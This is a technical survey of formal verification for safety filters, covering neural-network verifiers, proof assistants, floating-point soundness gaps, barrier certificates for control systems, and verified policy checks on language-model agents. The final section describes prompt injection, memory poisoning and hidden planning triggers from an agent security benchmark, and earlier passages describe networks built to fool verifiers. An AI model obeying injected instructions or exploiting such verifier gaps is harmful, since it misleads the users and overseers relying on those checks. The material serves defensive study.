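Each ReLU neuron is either off, with output 0, or on, with output b. The largest network that Zavatteri and colleagues tested has 100 hidden neurons, so there are up to 2^100 on/off combinations. Branch-and-bound verification aims to check most of them in groups. It takes a region of inputs and computes a range that is certain to contain every output, though the range may be wider than necessary. If the specification allows the whole range, the region needs no further checking. Otherwise the verifier splits the region and repeats the process on each part.

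A verifier can prove that y = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1) never exceeds 1 when x is between 0 and 2. The first term is at most 2 and the second is at least 0, so the first bound is y ≤ 2, which is too loose to prove the claim. The verifier then splits the range at x = 1. Below 1, the second term is 0 and the first is at most 1, so y ≤ 1. Above 1, both neurons are on and y = x − (x − 1) = 1. The claim therefore holds over the whole range.

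A verifier that keeps splitting until every neuron is fixed as on or off is complete, but it may take exponential time. Many tools stop earlier or compute bounds without splitting. These tools are faster and can handle larger networks, but they leave some true claims unproved.

### Program verifiers and proof assistants

Dafny, Verus and Nagini work on source code. The programmer writes preconditions and postconditions beside each function, and the verifier turns both the code and the conditions into formulas for an SMT solver. Dafny is its own language, Verus covers a subset of Rust, and Nagini covers Python with type annotations. VeriGuard, a system that checks the actions of language-model agents, uses Nagini. When one function calls another, the verifier relies only on the called function's specification, so it can check a large program piece by piece.

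Loops are the usual obstacle. The verifier can't step through every iteration of a loop of unknown length, so the programmer has to supply a loop invariant. Suppose a filter adds up a list of payments and blocks the list if the total is over a limit. The invariant is that after i steps the running total equals the sum of the first i payments. If the invariant is missing or too weak, the verifier rejects the program even though it is correct.

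Lean can express almost any mathematical claim, and a language model can write the proof because Lean's kernel will reject one that contains an error. When this approach fails, it is typically because nobody finds a proof, which leaves the claim open. The user should also check which axioms an accepted proof uses before relying on it, because it may depend on "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, or on added axioms that assume what the proof was supposed to show.

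### Quick searches before the proof

A proof attempt may take many minutes, and most early candidates are wrong. The loop should therefore first use faster methods to look for an input on which the candidate violates the specification.

The simplest method is to run the candidate on random inputs, with extra ones near the edge of the safe region. If 2,000 uniformly random points reveal no failure, a tester can conclude with 95% confidence only that failures make up less than about 0.15% of the sampled region. A gradient attack starts from one input and changes it step by step in the direction that most reduces the safety margin. It can find failures that random points would almost never hit, but it can also stop at a point where every small step increases the margin, even though there is a failure elsewhere.

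A language model can also learn to look for counterexamples. Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026), in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, built a set of 4,707 false statements in undergraduate mathematics by removing one hypothesis at a time from true theorems. Each statement comes with a Python program that checks proposed counterexamples. On 201 statements held out for testing, a model with four billion parameters found a counterexample on its first attempt for 30%, and for 50% after reinforcement learning. With eight attempts, the trained model found one for 68%.

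The first stage of training, in which the model only imitated counterexamples, also reduced the share of true theorems that it recognised as true from 27% to 0%. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only complete success then raised this share to about 65%. A generator that fails to recognise true theorems will report failures in correct programs. These false reports do little harm if the loop runs the candidate on each reported input and discards the inputs that it handles correctly.

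That check has to be reliable. One author reviewed 177 decisions by the Python checkers and found that 2 of 101 accepted counterexamples were invalid and 2 of 76 rejected ones were valid. For a short filter the check is usually simpler, because it only has to evaluate the program and the specification on one known input. Zouak and colleagues tested mathematical statements rather than filters, so it is still unknown how well such a generator would do on filters.

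### Combining solvers and Lean: LLM2Cert

*LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these methods to prove the safety and stability of systems that change over time according to known equations. It proves safety with a barrier certificate, a function B of the system's state that is at least 0 on every starting state and below 0 on every unsafe state. If B is increasing whenever it equals 0, the system can never get from a starting state to an unsafe one. It proves stability with a Lyapunov function, which is 0 at the resting point, positive elsewhere and never increasing as the system moves.

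A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, proposes the certificate and, where necessary, a controller. The program derives a list of proof obligations, one for each condition of the relevant theorem, and tests them on sampled states. If it finds no violation, it sends each obligation either to SMT solvers, which have 30 seconds, or to Lean. An "unsat" answer proves the obligation, and a genuine counterexample goes back to the model, which proposes a new candidate. After a timeout or a delta-sat answer, the obligation goes to Lean. There the model has up to six rounds to write a proof, and it can't change the statement it has to prove.

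In one example the state is a point (x₁, x₂) in the plane. The starting states form a disc of radius 0.6 around the origin, and the unsafe states form a disc of radius 1 around (2, 2). The model proposed B = 1 − x₁² − x₂², which is 0 on the circle of radius 1 around the origin. Solvers quickly proved three of the four obligations, namely that the controller stays within its limits and that B has the right sign on each disc. The fourth obligation was that B increases over time whenever the state is on the circle. The formula for this contains cos x₁, which Z3 and another solver, Yices, do not support. dReal needs bounds on its variables, and the example sets none. cvc5 ran out of time. The model then wrote a Lean proof, which the kernel accepted on the third attempt. The proof shows that, on the circle, two terms in the rate of change of B add up to at least 1, another is never negative, and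 the last is at least −0.7, so B increases at a rate of at least 0.3.

LLM2Cert verified 81 of the 105 systems in its benchmark, or 77.1%. With solvers alone it verified 57, and with Lean alone 60. The 81 successes involved 296 obligations, of which solvers proved 253 and Lean 43. Solvers were much faster than Lean when they worked, and giving them 15 minutes per obligation instead of 30 seconds added only one certificate. The model repaired 21 of 26 failed Lean proofs when given the type of error, its location and the remaining goal, but only 1 when told just that the proof had failed.

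LLM2Cert keeps the original conditions, whereas earlier tools often relax them. A Lyapunov function has to be positive arbitrarily close to a point where it is 0, so a delta-complete solver will report a near miss there at any tolerance. Tools commonly avoid this by leaving out a small region around the point, but then the proof doesn't cover the states inside it. Cao and colleagues compared five earlier tools on the 51 systems that at least one of them supports. The tools verified 19 systems under their own conditions, but only 11 of these certificates held under the original ones. Four of the others gave delta-sat answers, and four sum-of-squares certificates failed a strict recheck. LLM2Cert verified 40 of the 51 systems but missed two that earlier tools had verified.

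In eight cases Lean proved an obligation after dReal had returned delta-sat, so those eight delta-sat results were spurious. This doesn't show how often delta-sat is spurious in general, because the count includes only certificates that eventually passed. For most of the 24 systems that LLM2Cert did not verify, the run timed out or produced no usable candidate, so it doesn't show whether the system is safe. The overall percentage also depends on which systems are in the benchmark, which Cao and colleagues assembled themselves.

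### When the proof uses real numbers and the program does not

Most of these methods treat values as exact real numbers, but deployed programs usually compute in floating point, which rounds each result. The common float32 format keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal ones.

Even the tank filter from the first section can fail because of this. It allows an amount a if the level h plus a is at most 100 litres. Suppose h is 100 and a is one millionth of a litre. In float32 the sum rounds to exactly 100, so the filter allows the action. If the program also tracks the level by adding up the amounts it allows, the recorded level stays at 100, and after a million such steps the tank holds a litre too much. The proof is still valid for real numbers, but it doesn't cover a program that uses float32.

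Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, found the same gap in a formally verified tool. Tobler and colleagues (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks*, had used Dafny to verify a program that certifies image classifiers. It certifies an image if no other image within a distance ε can receive a different label. This holds if m is greater than Lε for every other label, where m is the margin by which the winning label leads that label and L limits how much the margin can change per unit of distance. The certifier computes in exact fractions, but its proof assumes that the classifier does too.

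Murray took a classifier of handwritten digits and added a million to the value of every neuron in its last hidden layer, then adjusted the output layer to subtract the effect. In exact arithmetic the two changes cancel almost completely, and L stays the same. In float32, adding 0.01 to a million gives a million, so small differences between neurons disappear before the subtraction. The classifier's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. The certifier approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images, and for 24 of these Murray found a nearby image that the classifier labels differently. The same change to two other classifiers led to 204 and 370 false certificates. The search was not exhaustive, so there may be more.

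For the unaltered classifiers, a gradient attack found no false certificates at the usual distances. Another search found some, but only at distances of about two millionths or less, so the gap may have little practical effect for ordinary models. It is a greater concern when someone who gains from a false certificate chooses the weights. A learner rewarded for each acceptance is in a similar position.

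Murray's remedy is to demand a larger margin:

$$\hat m(x) - L\varepsilon - (E_{\text{centre}} + E_{\text{ball}}) > 0$$

Here m̂(x) is the margin as the computer calculates it, E_centre bounds the rounding error at the image x, and E_ball bounds it at every image within distance ε. Both bounds are necessary because the argument goes from the computed margin at x to the exact margin at x, then to the exact margin at the other image, and finally to the computed margin there. The new check rejected every certificate that Murray had refuted, and on most of the models it rejected few valid ones.

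The order of additions can matter, because rounding can make (a + b) + c differ from a + (b + c). *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) presents networks that detect the order and precision of the machine's arithmetic and change their behaviour accordingly. These networks misled every verifier tested in the paper. Murray's error bounds hold for any order of additions, but the machine-checked version of the proof assumes one order.

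Someone writing a short filter can often avoid the problem. The tank program could count whole millilitres, so that a solver could check the exact bit operations. Where real numbers are unavoidable, it helps if the proof leaves a margin for rounding error. In the LLM2Cert example, B increases at a rate of at least 0.3 and would still increase if rounding shifted both control inputs by 0.1.

### The solver, the translation and the compiler

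LLM2Cert proved 296 obligations, but 253 of them rely on a solver's "unsat" answer rather than a proof checked by Lean. Some solvers can export a proof for an independent program to check. Running a second solver is easier but gives weaker assurance, since both solvers may make the same error.

Someone also has to translate the program and its environment model into the verifier's language. If the translation drops a minus sign, the verifier may prove a true statement about the wrong system. LLM2Cert uses hashes to confirm that the statement stays the same during the proof, but this can't show that the statement was right to begin with. A useful test is to compare the outputs of the original program and the translated formula on the same random inputs. Murray's proofs are machine-checked in Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean, but the certifier used in the experiments is a separate Python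 program that hasn't been proved correct.

Some settings let the compiler reorder floating-point additions for speed, which can change the results after the proof is complete. An engineer should therefore record the compiler version and settings with the proof, and repeat the tests on the compiled program.

### Comparison of verifiers

| Verifier | Problem class | What success means | Typical failure |
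|---|---|---|---|
| SMT solver over bits | Whole-number code of fixed width | No violating input exists, wraparound included | Timeout on multiplication or division |
| SMT solver over linear arithmetic | Linear rules, small ReLU networks | No violating real-valued input exists | Too many cases; rounding in the deployed program |
| Delta-complete solver | Nonlinear functions with bounded inputs | "Unsat" is exact; "delta-sat" proves nothing either way | Near misses where a condition has no slack |
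| Sum-of-squares optimiser | Polynomials | A proof, once the identity holds in exact arithmetic | Rounded coefficients; no certificate of the chosen size |
| Branch and bound | Neural networks | Safe bounds cover every region of the inputs | Exponential splitting; loose bounds; rounding |
| Dafny, Verus, Nagini | Source code with written conditions | The code meets its postconditions whenever its preconditions hold | Missing or weak loop invariant |
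| Lean | Almost any mathematical statement | The kernel accepts a proof of the exact statement | Nobody finds a proof in time |
| Sampling, gradient attack, trained generator | Any program that can run | A failure is conclusive; finding none proves nothing | Misses rare failures |

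## Building safety filters for physical control systems

The braking rule from the earlier examples checks one second of driving at a time, yet it protects the car for as long as the brakes work. This works because a simple formula gives the stopping distance. Drones and balancing robots usually have no such formula, so a synthesiser has to find the states from which the system can stay safe, along with actions that keep it in those states.

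### How a condition on one step gives safety for all time

A filter that checks only whether the next state is safe can still lead to a crash. A car one metre from an obstacle and approaching it at 20 m/s has not hit anything yet, but no action can prevent the collision. The filter therefore has to keep the system inside an invariant I, which is usually smaller than the set of safe states.

Let S₀ be the set of starting states, S_u the set of unsafe states, A the set of available actions and f(s, a) the state that follows when the system takes action a in state s. The invariant has to satisfy three conditions:

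$$S_0 \subseteq I, \qquad I \cap S_u = \varnothing, \qquad \forall s \in I\;\; \exists a \in A:\; f(s,a) \in I$$

The set I contains every starting state and no unsafe state, and from each state in I at least one action leads to a state in I. Choosing such an action at every step keeps the system in I, and therefore safe, for all time, as with the tank in the first section. For the braking car, I is the set of states with d ≥ v²/10, and braking always keeps the car in I.

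Checking single steps is equivalent to checking whole trajectories. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024) state in *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* that, under a fixed controller, trajectories starting in a set of states stay in it and remain safe for ever exactly when every state in the set is safe and leads in one step to a state in the set.

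The third condition is hard for a solver because it contains "there is" inside "for all". Most tools avoid this by choosing a fallback controller k in advance. The verifier then only has to prove that f(s, k(s)) is in I for every s in I.

A barrier function B describes the invariant with a single number per state, so that I is the set where B(s) ≤ 0. For a system that moves in steps from s to s′ under the fallback controller, these conditions are sufficient:

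$$B(s) \le 0 \;\text{ on } S_0, \qquad B(s) > 0 \;\text{ on } S_u, \qquad B(s') \le B(s) \;\text{ for every step}$$

For a system that moves continuously, Edwards and colleagues replace the third condition with one on the rate of change:

$$\dot B(s) < 0 \quad \text{wherever } B(s) = 0$$

This is the barrier certificate that LLM2Cert uses, with the signs reversed. A system that moves in steps could jump over the boundary without landing on it, so it needs a condition on whole steps.

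### Shields computed from a finite model

Researchers often call a filter that replaces unsafe actions a shield. The first shields for reinforcement learning appeared in 2018 and worked only on models with finitely many states and actions, as Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019) note in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*. For such a model, a program can compute the invariant without a template or a learner.

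Suppose a car moves along a row of cells at a speed of 0 to 3 cells per step. At each step it either holds its speed or reduces it by 1, and then moves that many cells. The program starts with the set of all states in which the car has not passed the last free cell, and repeatedly removes the states from which even braking leads out of the set. The first round removes speed 2 with 0 cells left, and speed 3 with 0 or 1 cells left. The second round removes speed 3 with 2 cells left, because braking leads to speed 2 with 0 cells left. The third round removes nothing, so the remaining states are an invariant.

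The shield then allows any action that leads to a remaining state. At speed 2 with 3 cells left, the car may hold its speed, but with 2 cells left it must brake. The remaining states form the largest invariant for this model, so no correct shield is more permissive.

Grids are hard to use for large systems because the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 values per variable, four variables give 10^8 states and 18 give 10^36. A coarser grid has fewer cells, but each cell then represents many real states, and the program has to assume that the system could reach any cell reachable from any of those states. This assumption may rule out so many states that nothing useful remains. Zhu and colleagues report that automatic tools for building such grids often take hours even for simple systems with four variables. A barrier function avoids the grid by describing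 infinitely many states with one formula.

### The model, and what to do when it is wrong

The first step in building a filter for a continuous system is to write down how its state changes. Zhu and colleagues start from equations for the rate of change g and convert them into steps of length t with Euler's method, which assumes that the rate stays constant during each step:

$$s' = s + g(s,a)\,t$$

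Their proof covers the state at the end of each 0.01-second step but not the moments in between. Edwards and colleagues prove safety at every moment, but they assume that the controller adjusts its action continuously, whereas a digital controller holds each action until its next update.

Zhu and colleagues also replace functions such as sines with polynomials. The simplest replacement, sin η ≈ η, is 2% too high at 20° and 57% too high at 90°. Adding a cubic term reduces the error at 90° to about 7.5%.

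If the equations are unknown, an engineer can estimate them. In *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies*, Shi, He and colleagues (2024) change each input slightly, measure the effect and fit a linear model. Across 5,000 steps on each of eight systems, the predictions had an average error of about 3 × 10⁻⁸. This error is very small, but it was measured only in states the systems visited, and a filter matters most in states they rarely visit.

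Even exact equations can contain the wrong numbers, and the proof then no longer applies. For example, a drone may carry a heavier load than its designers expected, or ice may reduce a car's grip. One remedy is to prove safety for a range of conditions. Zhu and colleagues add a disturbance to the rate of change, and the proof has to hold for every value of the disturbance within fixed bounds. In their lane-keeping test, the disturbance represents the curvature of the road. For the braking car, a designer who knows only that the brakes deliver between 4 and 5 m/s² would assume 4. The distance needed to hold 20 m/s for another second and then stop would rise from 60 to 70 metres.

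Wider bounds make the filter less permissive, and beyond some point no invariant exists. If rain can fall into the tank, for example, no threshold can keep a full tank from overflowing, because the level rises even when the filter adds no water. The filter would need a stronger action, such as opening a drain.

The bounds also need evidence. Zhu and colleagues assume that a system can estimate them accurately while it runs, by fitting a normal distribution to its measurements. But a normal distribution has no limits, so disturbances will sometimes exceed any bound taken from it. If the bound is three standard deviations and the disturbances are independent, about one in 370 will exceed it, or about one every four seconds at 100 steps per second. The proof does not cover these disturbances, although a single one may do no harm.

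A filter can also check the model while it runs. After each step it compares the measured state with the states that the model allows, and if they disagree it switches to the fallback action and raises an alarm. This check may come too late. Suppose the filter assumes that a car can brake at 5 m/s², but on ice it can brake at only 2 m/s². At 20 m/s and 60 metres from an obstacle, the filter allows the car to hold its speed for another second. When the car then brakes, the check detects the mismatch at once, but the car still hits the obstacle at about 15 m/s. Switching to the fallback action doesn't prevent the crash, because the proof that this action is safe also relied on 5 m/s². The check is more useful if it finds the error before the system needs its full safety margin, for example by measuring the deceleration whenever the car brakes lightly.

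Once the engineer knows what has changed, synthesising a new filter may be quicker than retraining the controller. Zhu and colleagues trained a neural controller on a pendulum, then made the pendulum 0.3 kg heavier, and the controller failed in 77 of 1,000 simulated runs. They synthesised a filter for the heavier pendulum in 581 seconds, and it prevented these failures. Training networks of this size took at least 1,500 seconds. Disturbance bounds and runtime checks do not protect against a mode of behaviour that the model omits and that has not yet occurred.

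These methods also assume that the filter has an accurate measurement of the current state. If a distance sensor may be wrong by up to a metre, the filter has to treat every obstacle as one metre closer than it appears.

### Template, learner and verifier on a stiffening spring

The template needs a formula for the fallback controller and one for the barrier function. Zhu and colleagues use a weighted sum of the state variables for the controller and a polynomial of degree 4 or less for the barrier.

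The learner trains the fallback controller to imitate the neural controller that the filter will protect, because a fallback that resembles the network should seldom need to override it. The learner changes the fallback's weights slightly in a random direction and in the opposite direction, and simulates both versions. It then moves the weights towards the version with the better score, which rewards actions close to the network's and heavily penalises reaching unsafe states.

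The verifier looks for polynomial coefficients that satisfy the three barrier conditions. These conditions are linear in the coefficients, so an optimiser can search efficiently for a sum-of-squares proof. If the search fails, it returns no counterexample, and the controller may in fact be safe. Zhu and colleagues therefore use starting states as counterexamples, in the following loop:

1. Choose a starting state that no stored invariant contains.
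2. Synthesise a controller and try to verify it for all starting states within some radius of the chosen one. The first radius is large enough to include them all.
3. If verification fails, halve the radius and repeat step 2.
4. If it succeeds, store the controller and its invariant. Stop if an SMT solver proves that the stored invariants contain every starting state, and otherwise return to step 1.

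Their example is the Duffing oscillator, which behaves like a spring that becomes stiffer as it stretches. The state consists of a position x and a velocity y, and the action a is a force:

$$\dot x = y, \qquad \dot y = -0.6y - x - x^3 + a$$

The oscillator starts with x between −2.5 and 2.5 and y between −2 and 2, and it is unsafe if either goes below −5 or above 5.

The loop first chose the state (−0.46, −0.36). It could not verify a controller for all the starting states, but after shrinking the region it verified the controller a = 0.39x − 1.41y with the invariant E₁ ≤ 0, where E₁ is a twelve-term polynomial in x and y that begins with 20.9x⁴ and ends with −680.

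The next counterexample was the starting state (2.249, 2), where E₁ is about 1,129. From there the loop found a second controller, a = 0.88x − 2.34y, with the invariant E₂ ≤ 0. E₂ is also a polynomial of degree 4, and it has ten terms.

At (2.249, 2), E₂ is about −164. The two invariants together contain every starting state, so the loop stopped. The finished program uses the first controller if E₁ ≤ 0, the second if only E₂ ≤ 0, and otherwise aborts. Neither controller alone has a proof that covers every starting state.

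Only the first invariant contains the corner (−2.5, −2), where E₁ is about −1.2. Rounding its leading coefficient from 20.9 to 21 would leave that corner outside both invariants. An auditor should therefore run the exact-arithmetic check on the coefficients in the deployed program.

Zhu and colleagues note that the loop may never end, since the radius can keep shrinking. It ended on all 15 systems they tested, taking from 41 seconds to about 20 minutes.

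### The fallback action at runtime

The deployed filter uses the model to predict the state that would follow the neural controller's action. If that state lies in a stored invariant, the filter allows the action. Otherwise it applies the verified controller's action. The next state is inside an invariant in both cases, so the same argument applies at the following step. If the model includes disturbances, the filter has to check every next state the disturbance bounds allow.

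Zhu and colleagues simulated each system 1,000 times for 5,000 steps. The neural controllers without filters broke the specification on eight of the 15 systems, and the filtered ones never did. The guarantee comes from the proof, and the simulations mainly test whether the program implements it correctly. The filters increased running time by 2% to 21%.

The verified controller could also run the system alone, but it performs worse. On a cart that balances a pole, the filtered network took 681 steps on average to settle, while the verified controller took 1,913.

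### Permissiveness

One measure of permissiveness is how often the filter intervenes, but a high count doesn't always mean the filter is too strict. In a platoon of eight cars, the neural controller failed in 40 runs, but the filter intervened 1,080 times. Zhu and colleagues found that all of these interventions were necessary, because the network often proposed another unsafe action straight after a correction. On their largest system, an oscillator with 18 variables, the filter intervened 93,703 times, about a quarter of them unnecessarily.

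The shape of the invariant matters too. A polynomial of higher degree can fit the safe region more closely, but it takes longer to find. Zhu and colleagues varied the degree on three systems and counted the interventions:

| System | Degree 2 | Degree 4 | Degree 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | none found in 2 hours | 40,542 | 30,787 |
| Self-driving car | none found in 2 hours | 128,851 | 123,671 |
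| Platoon of eight cars | 43,952 | 37,990 | none found in 2 hours |

The deployed program also has to evaluate the polynomial at every step. For the self-driving car, raising its degree from 4 to 8 prevented only 4% of the interventions but increased the running-time overhead from 7% to 27%.

Shi and colleagues tried to make the filter faster and more permissive. Their system, Aegis, leaves the barrier polynomial out of the deployed program. The filter computes a safe action K as a weighted sum of the state variables and compares it with the network's action c. If the two differ by more than a threshold λ, the filter applies K; otherwise, it allows c.

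Aegis chooses the weights with a counterexample loop. It starts with a standard control-theory method that balances deviations from the target against the effort of correcting them. It then uses linear programming to compute the set of states from which K keeps a linear model of the system safe for ever. Any starting state outside this set is a counterexample, and Aegis adjusts the weights until none remain.

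It chooses λ by Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical estimate of how well each threshold would perform and uses it to decide which one to simulate next. The aim is to minimise

$$\log(V+1) - \frac{V^*}{I+1}$$

where V is the number of safety violations, I the number of interventions and V* the number of necessary ones.

Shi and colleagues compared Aegis with the method of Zhu and colleagues on eight systems, again with 1,000 runs each. The neural controllers alone failed in 7.9% of runs on average, and neither filter allowed any failures. Aegis added 1.28 seconds of running time, compared with 2.76 for the earlier method. It intervened 313 times on average, compared with 473, and the share of its interventions that were necessary was 10.2% higher. One of the two cart-and-pole systems accounts for almost two-thirds of the difference in interventions, so the typical reduction is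 smaller than the average.

The proof in Aegis covers the safe action K on a linear model, but not the complete filter. The network's action may differ from K by up to λ at every step, and the proof does not rule out that these differences add up to a failure. When Shi and colleagues kept the verified weights but chose λ at random, the systems failed in 11.7% of runs, more often than with no filter. With a tuned λ there were no failures in 1,000 runs of each system, but for any one system this shows only that the failure rate is probably below 0.3%. A designer could extend the proof to the complete filter by treating the difference between the network's action and K as a disturbance of size λ and verifying K under that disturbance, though this would probably require a smaller λ and more interventions.

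The pendulum example in Shi and colleagues' paper is another reason to repeat the final check. With the printed model and weights, a pendulum that starts at 20° and 20° per second exceeds the limit of 30° per second after about half a second, even when K controls it throughout. If the printed matrices are meant to give the next state directly, K is safe, so the mistake is probably in the printed formula rather than the software.

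Aegis also slowed the neural controllers, which a count of interventions does not measure. They settled in 13.3 steps on average without Aegis and 23.6 with it. K alone took 25.1 steps, so the filtered systems lost most of the neural controllers' advantage in speed.

Aegis also requires the safe region to be convex, so a straight line between any two safe states must stay inside it. Limits on speed or angle meet this requirement, but a room with an obstacle in the middle does not.

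### Neural networks as barrier functions

A neural network can describe more complicated regions than a polynomial of low degree. Yang and colleagues train one to approximate a value function. Let h(s) be at most 0 when the state s meets the safety constraint. The value of a state is the worst level that h reaches on the trajectory that starts there under a fixed controller:

$$V(s) = \max_{t \ge 0} h(s_t) = \max\{\,h(s),\, V(s')\,\}$$

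The states with V(s) ≤ 0 are exactly those from which the controller stays safe forever, so they form its largest invariant. The second equality relates each state to the next one, and a network can learn V by reducing the difference between the two sides on random states. However, even a small error near the boundary can put unsafe states in the learned set. Yang and colleagues therefore prove only that every state with a network output of 0 or less is safe and leads to another such state, not that the network equals V.

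The training loop has three stages. The network first learns from random states. A gradient search then looks for counterexamples in large batches, and the network trains on them. When this search finds no more, an exact solver (mixed-integer linear programming) either proves both conditions or returns a counterexample that the search missed. If it returns a counterexample, training resumes.

Yang and colleagues had to overcome three difficulties:

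- Counterexamples lie close to the boundary of the invariant. A gradient search tends to push straight against the boundary and stall, so they turn it to run along the boundary instead.
- The exact solver slows down as the number of linear pieces in the network grows. For a system with four variables, verifying even a small network could take more than two hours. They train the network so that neighbouring states share the same pattern of on and off neurons, which reduces the number of pieces.
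- Training on counterexamples shrinks the invariant, and in some experiments it disappeared. They counter this by adding states that are safe now and lead into the invariant at the next step.

An empty invariant would satisfy both conditions, because they apply only to states inside it. They don't require the invariant to contain any particular starting state, so the user has to check that separately.

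Yang and colleagues verified networks for all nine of their control tasks, which have between two and six state variables. The resulting filter can protect any controller if the system starts inside the invariant. The proof requires the model, the fallback controller and the safety constraint to be piecewise linear. If a network approximates a curved model, the proof covers the network but not the approximation error.

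Edwards and colleagues train a controller network and a certificate network together, then check both with an SMT solver. The proof holds only for that controller, so a filter that relies on the certificate needs the same controller as its fallback. Alternatively, a designer can prove only that some suitable action exists in every state, and calculate that action at runtime by solving a small optimisation problem. This leaves more actions available but takes more computation at each step.

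Their framework also handles specifications that go beyond safety. A filter can often satisfy a pure safety specification by keeping the system still, so a designer may also want a proof that the system reaches a goal. For this, Edwards and colleagues use a function W that is at most 0 on the starting states and above 0 on the edge of the safe region. Wherever W is at most 0 and the system has not yet reached the goal, W has to fall at a minimum rate γ:

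$$\dot W(s) \le -\gamma < 0$$

The system cannot leave the safe region, because W would have to rise. It eventually reaches the goal, because W has a lowest value on that region and cannot keep falling forever. The guarantee ends when the system reaches the goal. The system may then leave the goal and even become unsafe, unless a second barrier function keeps it nearby.

### Control envelopes

An engineer can sometimes calculate the invariant symbolically, without a learner to propose candidates. The result is a control envelope, which gives, for each action, a condition under which it is safe. In the braking car example, let b be the deceleration that the brakes provide and T the time between decisions.

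The calculation starts from the fallback action. A braking car needs v²/(2b) metres to stop, so the invariant is d ≥ v²/(2b). Another action is safe if the car is still in this set when the next decision comes. If the car accelerates at a rate a for time T, it covers vT + aT²/2 metres and ends at speed v + aT. As long as the car does not come to a halt before the next decision, the condition is therefore

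$$d \ge vT + \frac{aT^2}{2} + \frac{(v+aT)^2}{2b}$$

This is the exact rule from the earlier example, d ≥ v + v²/10, when a = 0, b = 5 and T = 1. It reduces to d ≥ v²/(2b) when a = −b, so braking is always allowed inside the invariant. At 10 m/s, the car needs 10 metres to brake immediately, 20 metres to hold its speed for a second and then brake, and 28.4 metres to accelerate at 3 m/s² for a second and then brake.

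The formula holds for every value of b and T, so an engineer who fits weaker brakes can substitute the new number without repeating the proof. It is as permissive as possible for this model, because any action it forbids would lead to a state from which even full braking is too late. People can also read the formula and compare it with what they know about cars.

The method depends on finding a formula for what the fallback action does over time. Many nonlinear systems have no such formula, and the algebra grows quickly with the number of variables. An engineer can then use a simpler condition that implies safety but forbids some safe actions. A fallback that can switch between several actions gives an invariant at least as large as one with a single fixed action, but the formulas are longer.

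### How many state variables a proof can handle

The largest system that Zhu and colleagues verified has 18 state variables, but 16 of them belong to a filter that smooths a signal, so it was probably easier to verify than an 18-variable robot would be. Yang and colleagues' neural method handled systems with up to six variables, and Shi and colleagues tested systems with up to seven.

For polynomials, the number of coefficients sets the limit. A general polynomial of degree 4 has 15 coefficients in two variables and 4,845 in 16 variables, as in the platoon of eight cars. At degree 8 the platoon would need more than 700,000 coefficients, which explains why the optimiser found no invariant within two hours. For neural networks, Yang and colleagues report that verification time typically grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and that most earlier methods for neural certificates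 worked only on systems with fewer than four variables, or on systems of up to eight with a special structure. Two earlier projects verified stability for a humanoid and a quadrotor with six variables each, but training took hours and the verified regions were small.

Some methods handle much larger systems by giving up the guarantee. Shi and colleagues mention one that produces filters for systems with hundreds of variables, but these filters occasionally let unsafe actions through. For large systems, a designer may do better to verify a small model of the part that matters for safety, such as the distance and speed of a car, and treat everything else as a bounded disturbance. The proof then applies only if the disturbance stays within those bounds.

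## Building verified checks on the actions of language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program that prompts a language model for the next action, carries it out, feeds the result back to the model and repeats this until the task is finished. It acts through tool calls. Each call specifies a function, such as send_email or cancel_reservation, and its arguments, such as a list of recipients. The safety filter for such an agent is a policy check, a short piece of code that takes a proposed call and returns "allow" or "deny".

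An agent may propose a harmful call by mistake or because someone has misled it. In a prompt injection attack, for example, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or an email, and the model follows them as if the user had given them. A policy check can stop a harmful call regardless of why the model proposed it.

Engineers can describe a car or a pendulum with equations, but they have none for an inbox or an airline's booking system. Proofs about agents therefore mostly establish which tool calls or sequences of calls can go ahead, and rely on assumptions about what those calls do.

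### How VeriGuard builds a check

*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that turns a plain-language request into a Python policy check with a proof. One request in the paper's prompts forbids the agent to email addresses outside the company. The system also receives a description of the agent, including its task and the format of its inputs and outputs. The system then works in five steps.

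1. **Generation.** A language model writes the check and lists the arguments it needs. A separate prompt produces a set of logical rules, which cover both allowed and denied cases.
2. **Clarification.** A model looks for ambiguities, contradictions and hidden assumptions in the request and the rules. For the email request, it might ask whether a subsidiary counts as part of the company. The user answers these questions, or the model chooses the most plausible reading if no user is available.
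3. **Unit tests.** A model writes tests for ordinary, boundary and invalid inputs. When the check fails one, the error message goes back to the model, which corrects the code.
4. **Proof.** A model translates the rules into preconditions and postconditions, which together form the check's contract. Nagini, the verifier for Python, tries to prove that the code meets this contract. If it fails, its error message or counterexample goes back to the model for another attempt.
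5. **Enforcement.** While the agent runs, VeriGuard intercepts each proposed action, uses a model to fill in the check's arguments, and runs the check.

The proof step is a counterexample loop with a language model as the learner and Nagini as the verifier. The loop has a maximum number of rounds, so it can end without a proof. A check from such a system is proved correct only if the last round succeeded.

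A language model writes both the code and the contract, so it can make the same mistake in both. If it does, Nagini will prove that the code meets the wrong contract. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends on the user reviewing the contract by hand. This review matters because models often translate requirements badly. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, reports that on one benchmark only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning. An email rule is shorter than a planning problem, so models may translate it more accurately.

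### What the proof added in the tests

Miculicich and colleagues tested VeriGuard on Agent Security Bench, which has ten agents in scenarios such as finance and commerce. The benchmark includes four kinds of attack: instructions inserted into the user's request, instructions hidden in a tool's output, false entries in the agent's memory, and a hidden trigger that changes how the agent plans.

With Gemini 2.5 Flash and no defence, 51.9% of attacks succeeded on average. VeriGuard reduced this to 0%, and also reached 0% with three other models. But an unverified guardrail, in which a language model receives the same information as VeriGuard and judges whether the action complies, also reached 0% with all four. Miculicich and colleagues conclude that detecting simple violations is largely a solved problem for strong models.

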